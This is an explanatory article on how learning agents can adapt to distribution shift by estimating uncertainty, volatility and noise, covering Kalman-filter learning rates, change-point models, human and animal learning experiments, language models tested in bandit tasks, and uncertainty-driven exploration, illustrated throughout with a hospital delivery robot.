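# Using Predicted Uncertainty and Volatility to Adapt Learned Policies Under Distribution Shift

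## What does it mean to adapt to change before it happens?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts and observes the results, learns by trial and error. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, usually in the form of a neural network. Each action brings a reward, a number that scores the outcome, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Training fits the policy to particular conditions, but the agent may later act in different ones. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it can cause a policy that previously worked well to fail.

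In some methods, the agent estimates how uncertain its predictions are and how fast its environment is changing, then uses those estimates to adjust its behaviour before performance drops. Many other methods start adapting only after the drop.

Suppose a robot delivers medicines in a hospital. Its policy sets speed and steering from camera images and wheel readings. The robot earns reward for each delivery and loses a little for every second it takes and a lot for a collision. It learned this policy on a floor with good grip. Over the following months, the floor's coating wears away and the corridors slowly become slippery. The policy still sets the old speed for the corner by the pharmacy, and one day the robot slides into the wall.

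Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, how fast it is moving), a set of actions, and a probability p(s′, r ∣ s, a) that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A world model is a learned approximation of p. For example, it predicts from a speed and a braking command where the robot will come to rest. When the grip falls, the states and actions stay the same but the probabilities change, so p needs a time subscript. An environment whose dynamics or rewards change over time is called non-stationary.

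Whether an environment counts as non-stationary depends partly on what the state includes. If it included the grip of every metre of floor and the rule for how that grip wears, the robot would face one large stationary problem. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) mention this kind of construction in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* and leave it for future work. A real robot doesn't have those measurements, and nobody has written down the rule, so in practice the change comes from something the model leaves out.

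### What can shift

A slippery floor is only one way the hospital can stop matching the robot's training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) breaks a single step of interaction into five parts, each with its own generating function. A shift occurs when at least one of those functions changes.

| Part that changes | Written as | In the robot's case |
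|---|---|---|
| Starting states | p(s₀) | Deliveries begin from a new dock on another ward |
| Observations | p(o ∣ s) | A scratched lens blurs the camera image |
| The policy's own implementation | π(a ∣ s, o) | Engineers compress the network for a cheaper chip, and rounding alters some of its choices |
| Dynamics | p(s′ ∣ s, a) | The worn floor lengthens every slide |
| Rewards | p(r ∣ s, a, s′) | The hospital penalises late deliveries more heavily |

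Changes also differ in when they happen. If the change happens between training and use, as when a robot trained in one hospital starts work in another, the new conditions are out-of-distribution, meaning outside the range that training covered. If the change happens while the robot is working, the environment is non-stationary. A robot can face both kinds of change.

The breakdown matters because robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. In figures that Wibowo and colleagues took from the benchmark Robust-Gymnasium, a policy for a simulated running robot lost 84% of its total reward when noise of standard deviation 0.10 corrupted its observations, and 34% when noise of the same size corrupted its actions. This comparison is loose, because noise of the same size may not disturb observations and actions equally. Their own experiment gives a tighter one. Three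 standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) learned to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid, and at episode 250 the experimenters changed one of the five parts. When the obstacles began to move, DQN returned close to its earlier success rate, while PPO recovered little. When the field of view shifted by one cell, the performance of DQN and A2C dropped sharply and that of PPO only slightly. Five runs in a toy environment are too few to rank the algorithms, but they suggest that a claim of "robustness to distribution shift" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of shift.

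Not every change in the data counts as a shift under this taxonomy. Trolleys that move one cell per step change the image every second, but this is not a shift because the rule for their movement stays the same. Changes caused by the policy's own learning do not count either. Excluding them makes algorithms easier to compare, but these changes can also make error estimates unreliable. A robot that learns to slow down at corners will pass through different speeds and positions, so its old prediction errors may not describe its new ones. The broader sense of distribution shift, any difference between the conditions of training or calibration and the conditions of use, includes this case.

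A shift can also be invisible at first. Wibowo and colleagues construct an example in which an agent starts on the left of a room 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. After the shift, the agent starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera mirrors the image, so the agent still observes "left" 70% of the time. The agent can detect the shift only when it moves and the image moves the wrong way.

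### Uncertainty, change and noise

An agent needs to measure its uncertainty before it can act on it, and uncertainty comes in different kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more relevant data would reduce it. For example, the robot has never crossed the new wing and has no basis for predicting its grip there. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. Even on a familiar stretch, stray grit makes some stops slightly longer than others.

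A common way to separate the two uses several models and compares their forecasts. Let H stand for entropy, a measure of how open a forecast is: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a certainty. Then

epistemic part = H(average forecast) − average of H(each model's forecast).

Suppose two models forecast whether the robot will skid at a corner. If both give a 50% chance, the average forecast and each model's own forecast have 1 bit of entropy. The difference is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one model is certain the robot will skid and the other is certain it won't, the average is still 50%, but each model's own forecast has zero entropy. The difference is now 1 bit, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic, and data could settle which model is right.

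*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that with finite data, the formula only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove. The estimate can be far off because it is computed from the models' beliefs, which may not match the floor. The paper also finds that researchers use each of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several incompatible quantities. The division between the two also depends on the model in use. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone measures the coin's full physical state. Similarly, skids that look random to a robot become partly predictable once it can measure grip.

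*Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) describes such a measure, in which a wheeled robot estimates slipperiness from the difference between the speed its wheels imply and the speed at which its body moves. Suppose the delivery robot keeps a running estimate of grip from readings like these. The true grip drifts from day to day, and the variance of that drift is the volatility, v. Each reading also contains an error unrelated to lasting changes in grip, caused by something like a damp wheel or a crumb on the floor, and the variance of that error is the noise, s.

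*A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) stresses that high volatility and high noise (which it calls "stochasticity") call for opposite responses, even though both make the readings fluctuate. In a volatile corridor, the robot should rely on the newest readings because old ones soon become outdated, but in a noisy corridor it should average over many because a single reading is unreliable. The Kalman filter, a standard procedure for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy readings, sets the weight on each new reading for given values of v and s, but a real learner has to estimate those values.

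*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) analyses a model in which uncertainty about an option grows by the volatility, v, at every step when the agent does not try it. Noise is therefore roughly aleatoric, while volatility keeps adding epistemic uncertainty. If the robot last visited a corridor a month ago, it should trust its estimate for that corridor less now than it did then.

### Calibration, coverage and a range from past errors

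Stated uncertainty is useful only if it matches what happens, a property called calibration. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give the example that about 20% of all cases with a 20% forecast should turn out positive. Calibration does not imply accuracy. If the robot skids at one corner in five overall, a forecast of 20% at every corner is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding where to slow down.

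When a model predicts a quantity, such as stopping distance, the matching idea is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the predicted range. Conformal prediction uses past errors to build ranges with a chosen coverage. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, takes only a few steps.

Engineers set aside 100 braking trials that the world model was not trained on. For each trial, they record the absolute error, the gap between predicted and actual stopping distance. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 91st. If that error is 4 cm, a new prediction of 60 cm becomes a range from 56 to 64 cm, which has at least a 90% chance of containing the true distance.

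The engineers get 91 by multiplying (1 − α) by (n + 1) and rounding up, where n is the number of held-out errors and α is the tolerated miss rate. Here, 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof. The new error joins the 100 old ones to make 101. If the new case resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101, and it lies inside the range if its rank is 91 or lower. Ignoring ties, the chance of that is 91/101, or about 90.1%. The proof holds even if the world model is poor, but a poor model produces larger errors and therefore a wider range.

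The argument does require past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. A floor that becomes slippery with wear violates this condition because the slippery cases all come late. If the wear doubles every error, a margin of 4 cm covers only the cases whose error would previously have been 2 cm or less. If 60 of the 100 held-out errors were that small, coverage falls from 90% to about 60%, while the stated range stays the same width. Later variants of the method adjust the range as conditions change.

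Even on a stable floor, the 90% coverage is an average over cases. If nine stops in ten are on dry floor, coverage could be 95% on dry stretches and 45% on wet ones and still average 90%. A robot that relies on the average will greatly overestimate its coverage on wet floor, where a mistake does the most harm.

### Reacting and anticipating

Reactive adaptation changes a policy only after a change has shown itself in errors or rewards. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) describes one such agent, MORPHIN, which runs a statistical test during learning and adapts only when its performance changes significantly. Such an agent acts on evidence and leaves a working policy alone, but it adapts late. The delivery robot, for example, might have no clear evidence of a change until the collision. Chandak and colleagues call this delay a performance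 lag, and illustrate it with a case close to the robot's, a driving system whose tyres wear over time. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats the delay as a safety problem. Until learning catches up, the agent keeps executing the old policy in the new conditions, and harm can come in a burst even if the agent would have adapted eventually.

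Anticipatory adaptation uses a prediction to change a policy before the agent observes the loss that the change is meant to prevent. In *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025), a four-legged robot walked an indoor track that included a whiteboard smeared with cooking oil. The robot slipped and failed on the oil when its controller assumed fixed friction, but stayed up when the controller used friction predicted from camera images to change its limits on contact forces. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, describe a video-streaming agent that receives forecasts of network bandwidth. It lowers the picture quality before bandwidth drops, which reduces the time viewers spend waiting for the video to reload by 53%.

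There is no sharp line between reacting to change and anticipating it, since every prediction rests on something already observed. A robot that measures a little wheel slip on the straight and slows for the next corner has both reacted to the slip and anticipated a skid. An adjustment counts as anticipatory if it comes before the loss it is meant to prevent.

Anticipation takes three main forms. The most literal is to forecast the environment. Prognosticator, the algorithm of Chandak and colleagues, estimates how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode, fits a curve through those estimates, extrapolates it to future episodes, and adjusts the policy to raise the forecast performance. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) forecasts the environment's next model and optimises a policy in it. If the floor's grip has declined steadily all year,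 the delivery robot can train now for the grip expected next month. Chandak and colleagues limit their method to smooth change that the agent's actions do not influence, so it does not cover a sudden oil spill or a floor polished by the robot's wheels.

An agent can instead prepare responses during training and use an uncertainty signal to choose among them later. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, trained a four-legged robot with one mode that adapts to familiar conditions and a robust mode trained against an adversary that shoves the robot. Once the robot is deployed, a network draws several estimates of the current conditions from its recent motion. When the estimates agree, the policy adapts to them, and the more they scatter, the further the system shifts the policy towards the robust mode. This doesn't require anyone to predict what the floor will be like, but it depends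 on the estimates scattering when the floor is unfamiliar. If they agree but are wrong, the robust mode goes unused.

The remaining form of adaptation changes how fast the agent learns. An agent that expects high volatility adjusts its estimates more after each new observation than one that expects a stable world. The agent predicts how soon its current estimate of grip will be out of date, but not whether grip will rise or fall. If it mistakes noise for volatility, it will overreact to random errors in its readings.

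Tomashevskiy's agent combines these forms. It forecasts how much driving conditions will change over a short horizon and divides that by a threshold calibrated on shifts from which the agent recovered safely in time. When the ratio exceeds 1, the system tightens its limit on risk, and a shield replaces any action whose predicted risk is over the limit. In simulated motorway merging, this mainly reduced safety violations in the short window around a change. However, the simulated traffic switched regime with probability one half at every step, which left little pattern to forecast, so the benefit may come as much from general caution as from foresight.

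We cannot tell from theory alone whether anticipating change will improve decisions. In *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) proves that optimising investment decisions against a richer model cannot make them worse if the model is correct, but can if the model is an estimate. If each policy's estimated value may be off by up to η, a predicted improvement is certain to be real only when it exceeds 2η. For example, if each estimate may be off by up to 3 points, a predicted gain of 5 points could be a loss.

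One measure of whether anticipation makes policies more robust in practice is dynamic regret, the total reward lost compared with using the best policy at each moment. Evaluations should also report safety violations and recovery times, because a good average can hide one bad skid. Whether an agent's predictions stay calibrated when it adapts in advance is also an open question. A robot that slows down because its world model predicts long slides will collect little data on fast corners, and the 100 braking errors used to set its prediction ranges were recorded when it drove faster on a better floor.

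## How can a learner tell a changing world from a noisy one?

Suppose the delivery robot keeps a running estimate of the reward it earns on the route past the pharmacy, and one afternoon a trip yields a much smaller reward than expected. The cause may be lasting, like a worn floor, or a one-off, like a visitor standing in the way. The robot has to choose a learning rate, which is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the new reward that it closes. A rate of 0 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a rate of 1 replaces it with the new reward.

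### The best learning rate for a drifting reward

The Kalman filter gives the best learning rate for a simple version of this problem. In this version, the route's true average reward, x, drifts between trips with volatility v, and the reward on each trip is x plus a random error with variance s. The robot can't observe x directly, so it keeps an estimate, m, and a variance, P, which measures how far off m is likely to be.

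Before each trip the robot adds v to its uncertainty, because x may have moved since the last one. When the reward r arrives, it applies three formulas:

K = (P + v) / (P + v + s)

new m = m + K(r − m)

new P = (1 − K)(P + v)

K, the Kalman gain, is the learning rate. The denominator is the total variance of the surprise, r − m, and the numerator is the part of that variance that comes from the robot's uncertainty about x. If that uncertainty accounts for 39% of the variance, the robot should move its estimate 39% of the way to the new reward.

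When v and s stay constant, P settles at the level where drift adds as much uncertainty as each reward removes. At that point

P + v = (v + √(v² + 4vs)) / 2.

With v = 1 and s = 4, P + v is about 2.56, and the gain is 2.56 / 6.56, or about 0.39. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

| Volatility v | Noise s | Gain K | Remaining uncertainty P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.62 | 2.47 |
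| 1 | 16 | 0.22 | 3.53 |

Quadrupling either the volatility or the noise makes the robot less certain, but more volatility raises the gain to 0.62, while more noise lowers it to 0.22. The robot is most uncertain in the high-noise row, yet that is where it should learn slowest. A single measure of uncertainty therefore can't set the learning rate. Piray proves a matching result for exploration, which should increase with volatility and decrease with noise.

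The settled gain depends only on the ratio of v to s. Multiplying both by four, to v = 4 and s = 16, leaves the gain at 0.39.

### Reading the order of the rewards

The robot has to work out v and s from its rewards alone. Its clue is whether a sudden change in reward lasts. If a visitor in the corridor spoils one trip, the next reward returns to its usual level, but if a patch of floor wears through, the rewards stay low.

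The robot can tell volatility from noise by looking at how the reward changes from one trip to the next. Each change is the drift since the last trip, plus the new trip's noise, minus the last trip's noise, so its variance is v + 2s. Each trip's noise is added to one change and subtracted from the next, so the covariance between neighbouring changes is −s. The robot can therefore calculate the noise s as minus the covariance, and the volatility v as the variance plus twice the covariance.

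A noisy route might have v = 1 and s = 4, and a volatile route v = 7 and s = 1. On both, the change from trip to trip has a variance of 9, so a robot that looked only at the size of the fluctuations could not tell them apart. But the covariance between successive changes is −4 on the noisy route and −1 on the volatile one. The right gains are 0.39 for the noisy route and 0.89 for the volatile one. Swapping the gains would double the mean squared error of the robot's estimate on the noisy route, from 1.6 to 3.2, and make it about five times as large on the volatile route, 4.4 instead of 0.9.

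Telling the routes apart takes a fair amount of data. With 20 successive changes, the robot's estimate of the covariance is typically off by 2 or more, while the true values differ by only 3. With 100 changes, the typical error falls to about 1. If volatility itself shifts every few dozen trips, the robot may never collect enough data for an accurate estimate.

### Estimating volatility and noise together

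Piray and Daw designed a learner that estimates x, v and s at the same time and allows all three to change. Exact calculation is intractable, so the learner uses a particle filter, which maintains a large set of guesses called particles. Each particle is a pair of values for v and s, with its own Kalman filter. When a reward arrives, the learner gives more weight to the particles that predicted it well. The pairs also shift at random from trial to trial, so the set can follow a change in volatility or noise. In simulations that crossed two levels of volatility with two levels of noise, the learner's estimates tracked both, and its learning rate rose with volatility and fell with noise.

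Whatever part of a surprise the learner attributes to noise no longer counts as evidence of change. Statisticians call this explaining away, and it goes wrong when the learner can consider only one of the two explanations. Suppose the robot's designers fix s at 1, but the robot takes the noisy route, where s is 4. The robot measures a variance of 9, subtracts 2 for the noise it assumes, and concludes that v is 7. It then learns at a rate of 0.89 when it should use 0.39. A robot with v fixed at 1 makes the opposite mistake on the volatile route. It infers that s is 4 and learns at 0.39 when it should use 0.89.

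A learner that estimates only noise or only volatility adjusts its learning rate in the wrong direction when the other one changes. When Piray and Daw disabled the noise estimate in their model, its learning rate went up as noise increased. When they disabled the volatility estimate instead, the learning rate went down as volatility increased.

Several influential models are noise-blind in this sense. One is the volatile Kalman filter, which Piray and Daw (2020) themselves proposed in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*. It uses its errors to update its estimate of volatility but treats the noise as known. The review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes another, the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, which stacks an estimate of volatility on top of an estimate of how often each outcome occurs. Such models work well when noise is constant, but when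 it varies, they treat the noise as change.

Old experiments on animals suggest that brains track both volatility and noise. Hall and Pearce taught rats to expect a moderate shock after a tone, then made the shock stronger. Rats that had a few trials without a shock just before the change learned about the stronger shock faster than rats that did not. In the joint model of Piray and Daw, sudden surprises after a long stable period look like volatility, so learning speeds up. In other experiments, animals received food after a signal only half the time. Once the food ended, they took longer to stop expecting it than animals that had received it every time. Their outcomes were unpredictable from the start, which looks like noise, so learning slows down, whereas a learner that tracked only volatility would have sped up.

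Brain damage can produce the reversal that the model predicts. Healthy rats learned faster after the signals that went with food suddenly changed. Rats with lesions to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a region involved in learning about reward and threat, learned more slowly after the change than lesioned rats that had seen no change. A volatility-blind learner behaves the same way, because it treats the change as noise. But Piray and Daw were simulating results that others had already published, so the match is a weaker test of the model than a successful prediction would be.

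### Jumps instead of drift

The Kalman filter assumes that the hidden quantity moves a little at every step, which doesn't fit a sudden change such as an oil spill. Change-point models assume instead that the quantity stays constant for a while and then jumps. The chance of a jump at each step is fixed and is called the hazard rate.

Suppose the robot measures grip on a scale from 0 to 100. The hazard rate is 5%, and after a jump every value is equally likely. The robot is confident that grip is 50, and its readings have a noise variance of 4, so they typically miss by about 2 points. By Bayes' rule, the probability that grip has just jumped is about 2% for a reading of 54, about 55% for 57, and more than 99% for 60. After a reading of 60, the robot should replace its old estimate with the new reading, which means using a learning rate close to 1. A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.39 would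 still have 23% of the error left after three readings.

A change-point learner sets its learning rate by the size of each error, whereas a Kalman filter with known v and s settles on one gain for errors of every size. Which works better depends on how the world changes. When the world drifts steadily, the change-point learner responds too slowly to small errors and too strongly to large ones.

The noise problem remains after switching models. If the noise variance is 16 instead of 4, the same reading of 60 implies only an 11% chance of a jump. A learner that underestimates the noise will keep detecting jumps that never happened.

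### What people do

Behrens and colleagues began the modern line of human experiments in 2007. Their volunteers learned which of two options was more likely to pay out. The odds were stable in one part of the experiment and kept switching in the other, and the order of the two parts varied across volunteers. According to *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, the experiment gave the first evidence that people use a higher learning rate when the odds change often.

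Later studies have found the same effect, sometimes a large one. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. In the stable task, one car won 80% of the time throughout, and in the volatile task, the better car switched every 20 races. The average learning rate was 0.16 in the stable task and 0.47 in the volatile one. The experimenters told people at the start of each task which kind it was, so some of the difference may come from the announcement rather than experience.

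Researchers can't use experiments like these to study how people handle noise. The variance of a win-or-loss outcome depends only on the odds, so they can't raise the noise without changing the odds. They therefore turned to outcomes measured in points or positions.

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, gave 70 people six blocks of 60 trials. On each trial, people chose between two shapes, each of which brought a win and a loss of varying size. Volatility and noise changed independently from block to block. Outcomes covered about the same range in blocks with high volatility and low noise as in blocks with low volatility and high noise, so people had to use the order of outcomes to tell these blocks apart. They used a higher learning rate when volatility was high. Noise had no consistent effect, and when volatility was low, extra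 noise even raised the learning rate.

To find out why, Pulcu and Browning built an idealised observer that estimated both volatility and noise from the same outcomes. The intact observer adjusted correctly to both. When they removed its ability to follow changes in noise, its learning sped up far more in noisy blocks than people's did. When they instead removed its ability to follow changes in volatility, its learning slowed down in volatile blocks, unlike people's. The observer matched people best when its estimates were blurred, in the extreme case so much that it could only label volatility and noise as "high" or "low". On this account, people do estimate noise, but so coarsely that they mistake some of it for change.

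In larger studies, people do better at telling volatility from noise. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, tested 2,532 people online in a game where a hidden bird drops bags of coins and the player moves a bucket to catch them. Volatility came from the bird's movement, and noise came from wind. Dividing each bucket movement by the distance of the preceding miss gave a direct measure of the learning rate. On average, people raised their learning rate with volatility and lowered it with noise, and the effect of noise was the more reliable of the two. Another 723 people did the same in two games with win-or-lose outcomes, where volatility came from a hidden animal switching sides and noise came from waves displacing the treasure. *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity*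 (2024) had already reported contrasting effects of volatility and noise in two large experiments, and *Inferring the causes of noise from binary outcomes* reports them for yes-or-no feedback.

The results probably disagree with Pulcu and Browning's because the tasks differed. Fang and Piray's instructions named both sources, bird and wind, so players knew from the start that there were two things to separate. Pulcu and Browning's volunteers had to work this out while following wins and losses that varied separately. People can evidently tell drift from noise, but this ability seems easily disrupted.

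People also vary a lot in how they respond to noise and volatility. Fang and Piray classed 526 of their 2,532 players as clearly adjusting in the right direction to both. Another 349 looked noise-blind, learning faster when the wind picked up, and 315 looked volatility-blind. The rest fit none of these profiles. Noise-blind players scored somewhat higher on measures of anxiety and depression than volatility-blind players, who scored higher on measures of gambling and similar behaviour. The counts are rough because the estimates come from short blocks, so chance alone will put some people in the wrong group.

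One result goes against even the volatility effect. Lloyd, McKay and Furl (2025), in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, asked 181 people to pick apples in a simulated orchard. Each tree yielded less with every picking, and walking to a fresh tree took six seconds. In the volatile orchard, the starting yield and how quickly the trees ran out switched every 30 choices. Simulations showed that a higher learning rate would help there, and the researchers predicted in advance that people would use one. But people's fitted learning rates were lower in the volatile orchard than in the stable one. Their choices became more random instead, and people who showed this increase tended to collect slightly more apples.

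"Random" here means only that a choice differed from the one the fitted model predicted. The model tracked an average reward rate, so it might classify a sensible decision as random, such as leaving a tree early to check another after realising that the orchard had turned poor. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that people adapt to volatility only by changing their learning rate.

### Estimating volatility or just reacting to errors?

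People could have a higher average learning rate in a volatile block without estimating volatility. They may learn fast after each large error, and volatile blocks contain more of them. This difference matters because only a learner that has estimated that volatility is high can be ready for the next change.

Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, measured the learning rate at every observation. They had 96 people track a hidden quantity with a slider as new evidence arrived every 1.5 seconds. When the quantity was the position of someone throwing snowballs, the learning rate rose to nearly 1 at the first snowball after the thrower moved, then fell back. When it was the share of blue on a hidden colour wheel, the learning rate rose less sharply after a change and was still raised at the eighth observation. One blue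 result is weak evidence about the share of blue, so people needed several results before they could tell that it had changed. In both tasks, the average pattern of the learning rate over time correlated at 0.99 with that of an ideal change-point learner.

Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, go further and compute the learning rate from the current error alone. In their simplest model, the learning rate is the square of the error when the one parameter is set to 0.25. An error of 0.2 then gives a learning rate of 0.04, and an error of 0.9 gives 0.81. They conclude from simulations, a new experiment and a reanalysis of older data, including that of Behrens and colleagues, that the learning rate depends nonlinearly on the size of the error. If people follow such a rule, their average learning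 rate could rise in a volatile phase even if they keep no running estimate of volatility.

This kind of rule has trouble with noise, as its designers acknowledge. Large errors are common in a noisy world and carry little information about the future. The parameter must grow with the noise to keep the learning rate down, so the learner still has to estimate the noise.

*Learning environment-specific learning rates* (Simoens, Verguts and Braem, 2024) provides the best evidence that people can do more than react to recent errors. Volunteers played slot machines in two virtual casinos. In the stable casino, the better machine paid 80% of the time and stayed better for the whole block. In the volatile casino, it paid 90% of the time, but the two machines swapped roles every 16 to 24 visits. The casino was chosen at random on each trial, so half of all stays lasted a single trial. A learning rate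 that depended only on recent errors would therefore have carried over from one casino to the other.

People used a separate learning rate for each casino. In the first experiment, with 36 people, the probability that the learning rate was higher in the volatile casino was about 0.96, both after wins and after losses. In the second, with 51 people, it was above 0.99. Models in which the learning rate followed recent errors fitted the choices worse than the best model with a fixed pair of rates for each casino. Evidence for the difference also strengthened with practice. For learning from losses, the probability rose from 0.81 in the first block to 0.999 in the fourth, as expected if people were learning which rate to use in each casino.

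In a third experiment, both casinos were switched to the same intermediate volatility without announcement, but traces of the old learning rates remained. This is a modest form of anticipation, because the sight of the casino sets the learning rate before any error occurs there. The delivery robot could likewise learn fast in the entrance hall, where the floor changes with the weather, and slowly in a carpeted ward. The risk is that a remembered rate can persist after the conditions that justified it have changed, as happened in the experiment.

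However, the volatile casino was also less noisy, because a machine that pays 90% of the time is more predictable than one that pays 80% of the time. Lower noise, like higher volatility, calls for a higher learning rate. People clearly associated different learning rates with different casinos, but we can't tell from the first two experiments how much of the difference was due to volatility.

### Language models in the same tasks

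Researchers have put language models through similar tasks and fitted the same equations to their choices. In these tests, the prompt lists the model's earlier choices and their payoffs, and the model's parameters don't change. The fitted learning rate therefore describes how strongly the newest entries in the list influence the next choice.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds per condition, choosing in every round between two planets that might hold gold. When both planets held gold 25% of the time, the fitted learning rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.22. When one held gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, they ranged from 0.17 to 0.33. The odds never changed during a game, so a low learning rate was appropriate,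 and these figures are no evidence of how the models respond to volatility.

The models' rigid choices are more worrying. When both planets were equally poor and the models were at their least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses. In many games, the model settled on one planet, often the one listed first, and kept choosing it. Such an agent would be slow to notice when another option improved, because it rarely tries other options.

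The fitted numbers deserve some caution. Wang and colleagues capped the parameter that controls how consistently a player chooses the option it values more, and nearly every fit reached the cap of 5. At that value, a simulated player picks an option it values 0.25 higher only 78% of the time, far less often than these models repeated their choices. If the equations can't reproduce that repetition, the fitted learning rates may be wrong too. The experimenters also limited every answer to a single character, which left the models no room to reason before choosing.

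*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on a task in which the reward odds actually changed. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that its developers trained further on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. One of two options gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped at trial 50. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly after the swap, and in some of the 32 runs it never switched away from the option that had become worse. The original Llama 3.1 switched more convincingly.

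This probably happens because the extra training rewarded Centaur for predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones. People mostly repeat themselves, so "the same again" is usually a good prediction. A program that acts on its own predictions then repeats itself too, and leaves out the rare switches, which matter most after a change. Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with a simulated learner in this task, so the result doesn't measure how far Centaur falls short of real people. The task also had only one swap, so it doesn't test whether a model adjusts to how often swaps occur.

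*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) reports a far better result from a simulated market in which households with solar panels sell electricity to their neighbours. The grid bought power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sold it at 20, so sensible bids lay in between. One third of the bidders used the language model gpt-5-mini. Another third used epsilon-greedy, a standard trial-and-error method that mostly repeats the price that has paid best so far, and the rest bid at random. In the original market, the language model and epsilon-greedy did about equally well. The researchers then raised both grid prices by 7 cents and allowed no further training. The language model's results barely changed, while epsilon-greedy did worse than random bidding.

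However, the language model read the new limits directly from its prompt, which stated the grid's current prices, so it didn't have to detect the change. The random bidders also drew their bids from the new range, so they overtook epsilon-greedy, whose price records all came from the old market. The experiment shows that a language model can use an announced change at once, which is useful wherever someone can announce it. To test whether such a model can infer a change, an experimenter would have to leave the grid prices out of the prompt, so that only the results of past bids reveal the shift. The experimenter would also have to vary volatility and noise separately, as Fang and Piray did with the bird and the wind.

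## Should an agent explore more when it is more uncertain?

Besides setting a learning rate, the robot has to choose which route to take. Suppose four lead from the pharmacy to a ward. If the robot always takes the route with the highest estimated reward, it may never learn that another route has improved. If it keeps testing the others, it wastes deliveries on poor routes. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines. Exploration means trying an option to learn about it, and exploitation means taking the one that looks best.

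The usual advice is to explore whatever is most uncertain. Under one common rule, upper confidence bounds (UCB), the robot takes the route with the highest score m + c√(P + v). Here m is the route's estimated reward, P + v is the variance of the robot's belief about the route before the trip, as in the Kalman filter, and c sets how strongly the robot explores. With c = 2, a route with m = 10 and P + v = 1 scores 12. A route with m = 8 and P + v = 9 scores 14, so the robot tries it despite the lower estimate. Under another rule, Thompson sampling, the robot draws one random value from its belief about each route and takes the route with the highest draw. Wide beliefs can produce high draws, so the robot sometimes tries routes it is uncertain about.

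Neither rule accounts for why the robot is uncertain. Suppose P + v is 6 on two routes, but the noise variance s is 3 on one and 30 on the other. The Kalman formulas give a variance after one trip of 2 on the first route and 5 on the second. UCB gives both routes the same bonus, 2√6 or about 4.9, although a trip on the first reduces the variance four times as much.

According to Piray's result, which holds for a given P, an agent should explore more when volatility is higher and less when noise is higher. The usual advice to explore more when uncertain is therefore right if the uncertainty comes from volatility but wrong if it comes from noise.

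### What is it worth to look?

The proof relies on an imaginary choice called the retirement problem. Before each trip, the robot can either take one particular route or retire permanently on a fixed salary of λ per step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, which is less than 1. With γ = 0.95, a salary of λ forever is worth 20λ. The route's index is the salary at which the robot is indifferent between taking the route and retiring.

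Suppose a route gives a reward of either 10 or 0 on every trip, with equal odds, and the first trip reveals which. If the route is good, the robot stays on it, which is worth 200 from the next step on. If it is bad, the robot retires. Trying the route is worth 5 + 0.95 × (100 + 10λ), and retiring at once is worth 20λ. The two are equal when λ is about 9.5, which is the route's index. The route's expected reward is only 5, so the other 4.5 is the value of learning whether the route is good. If no trip ever revealed anything, the index would be 5.

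The index is always the expected reward plus an exploration bonus. Adding 3 to every reward on a route raises the break-even salary by exactly 3 and changes nothing else, so the bonus depends only on P, v, s and γ, not on m.

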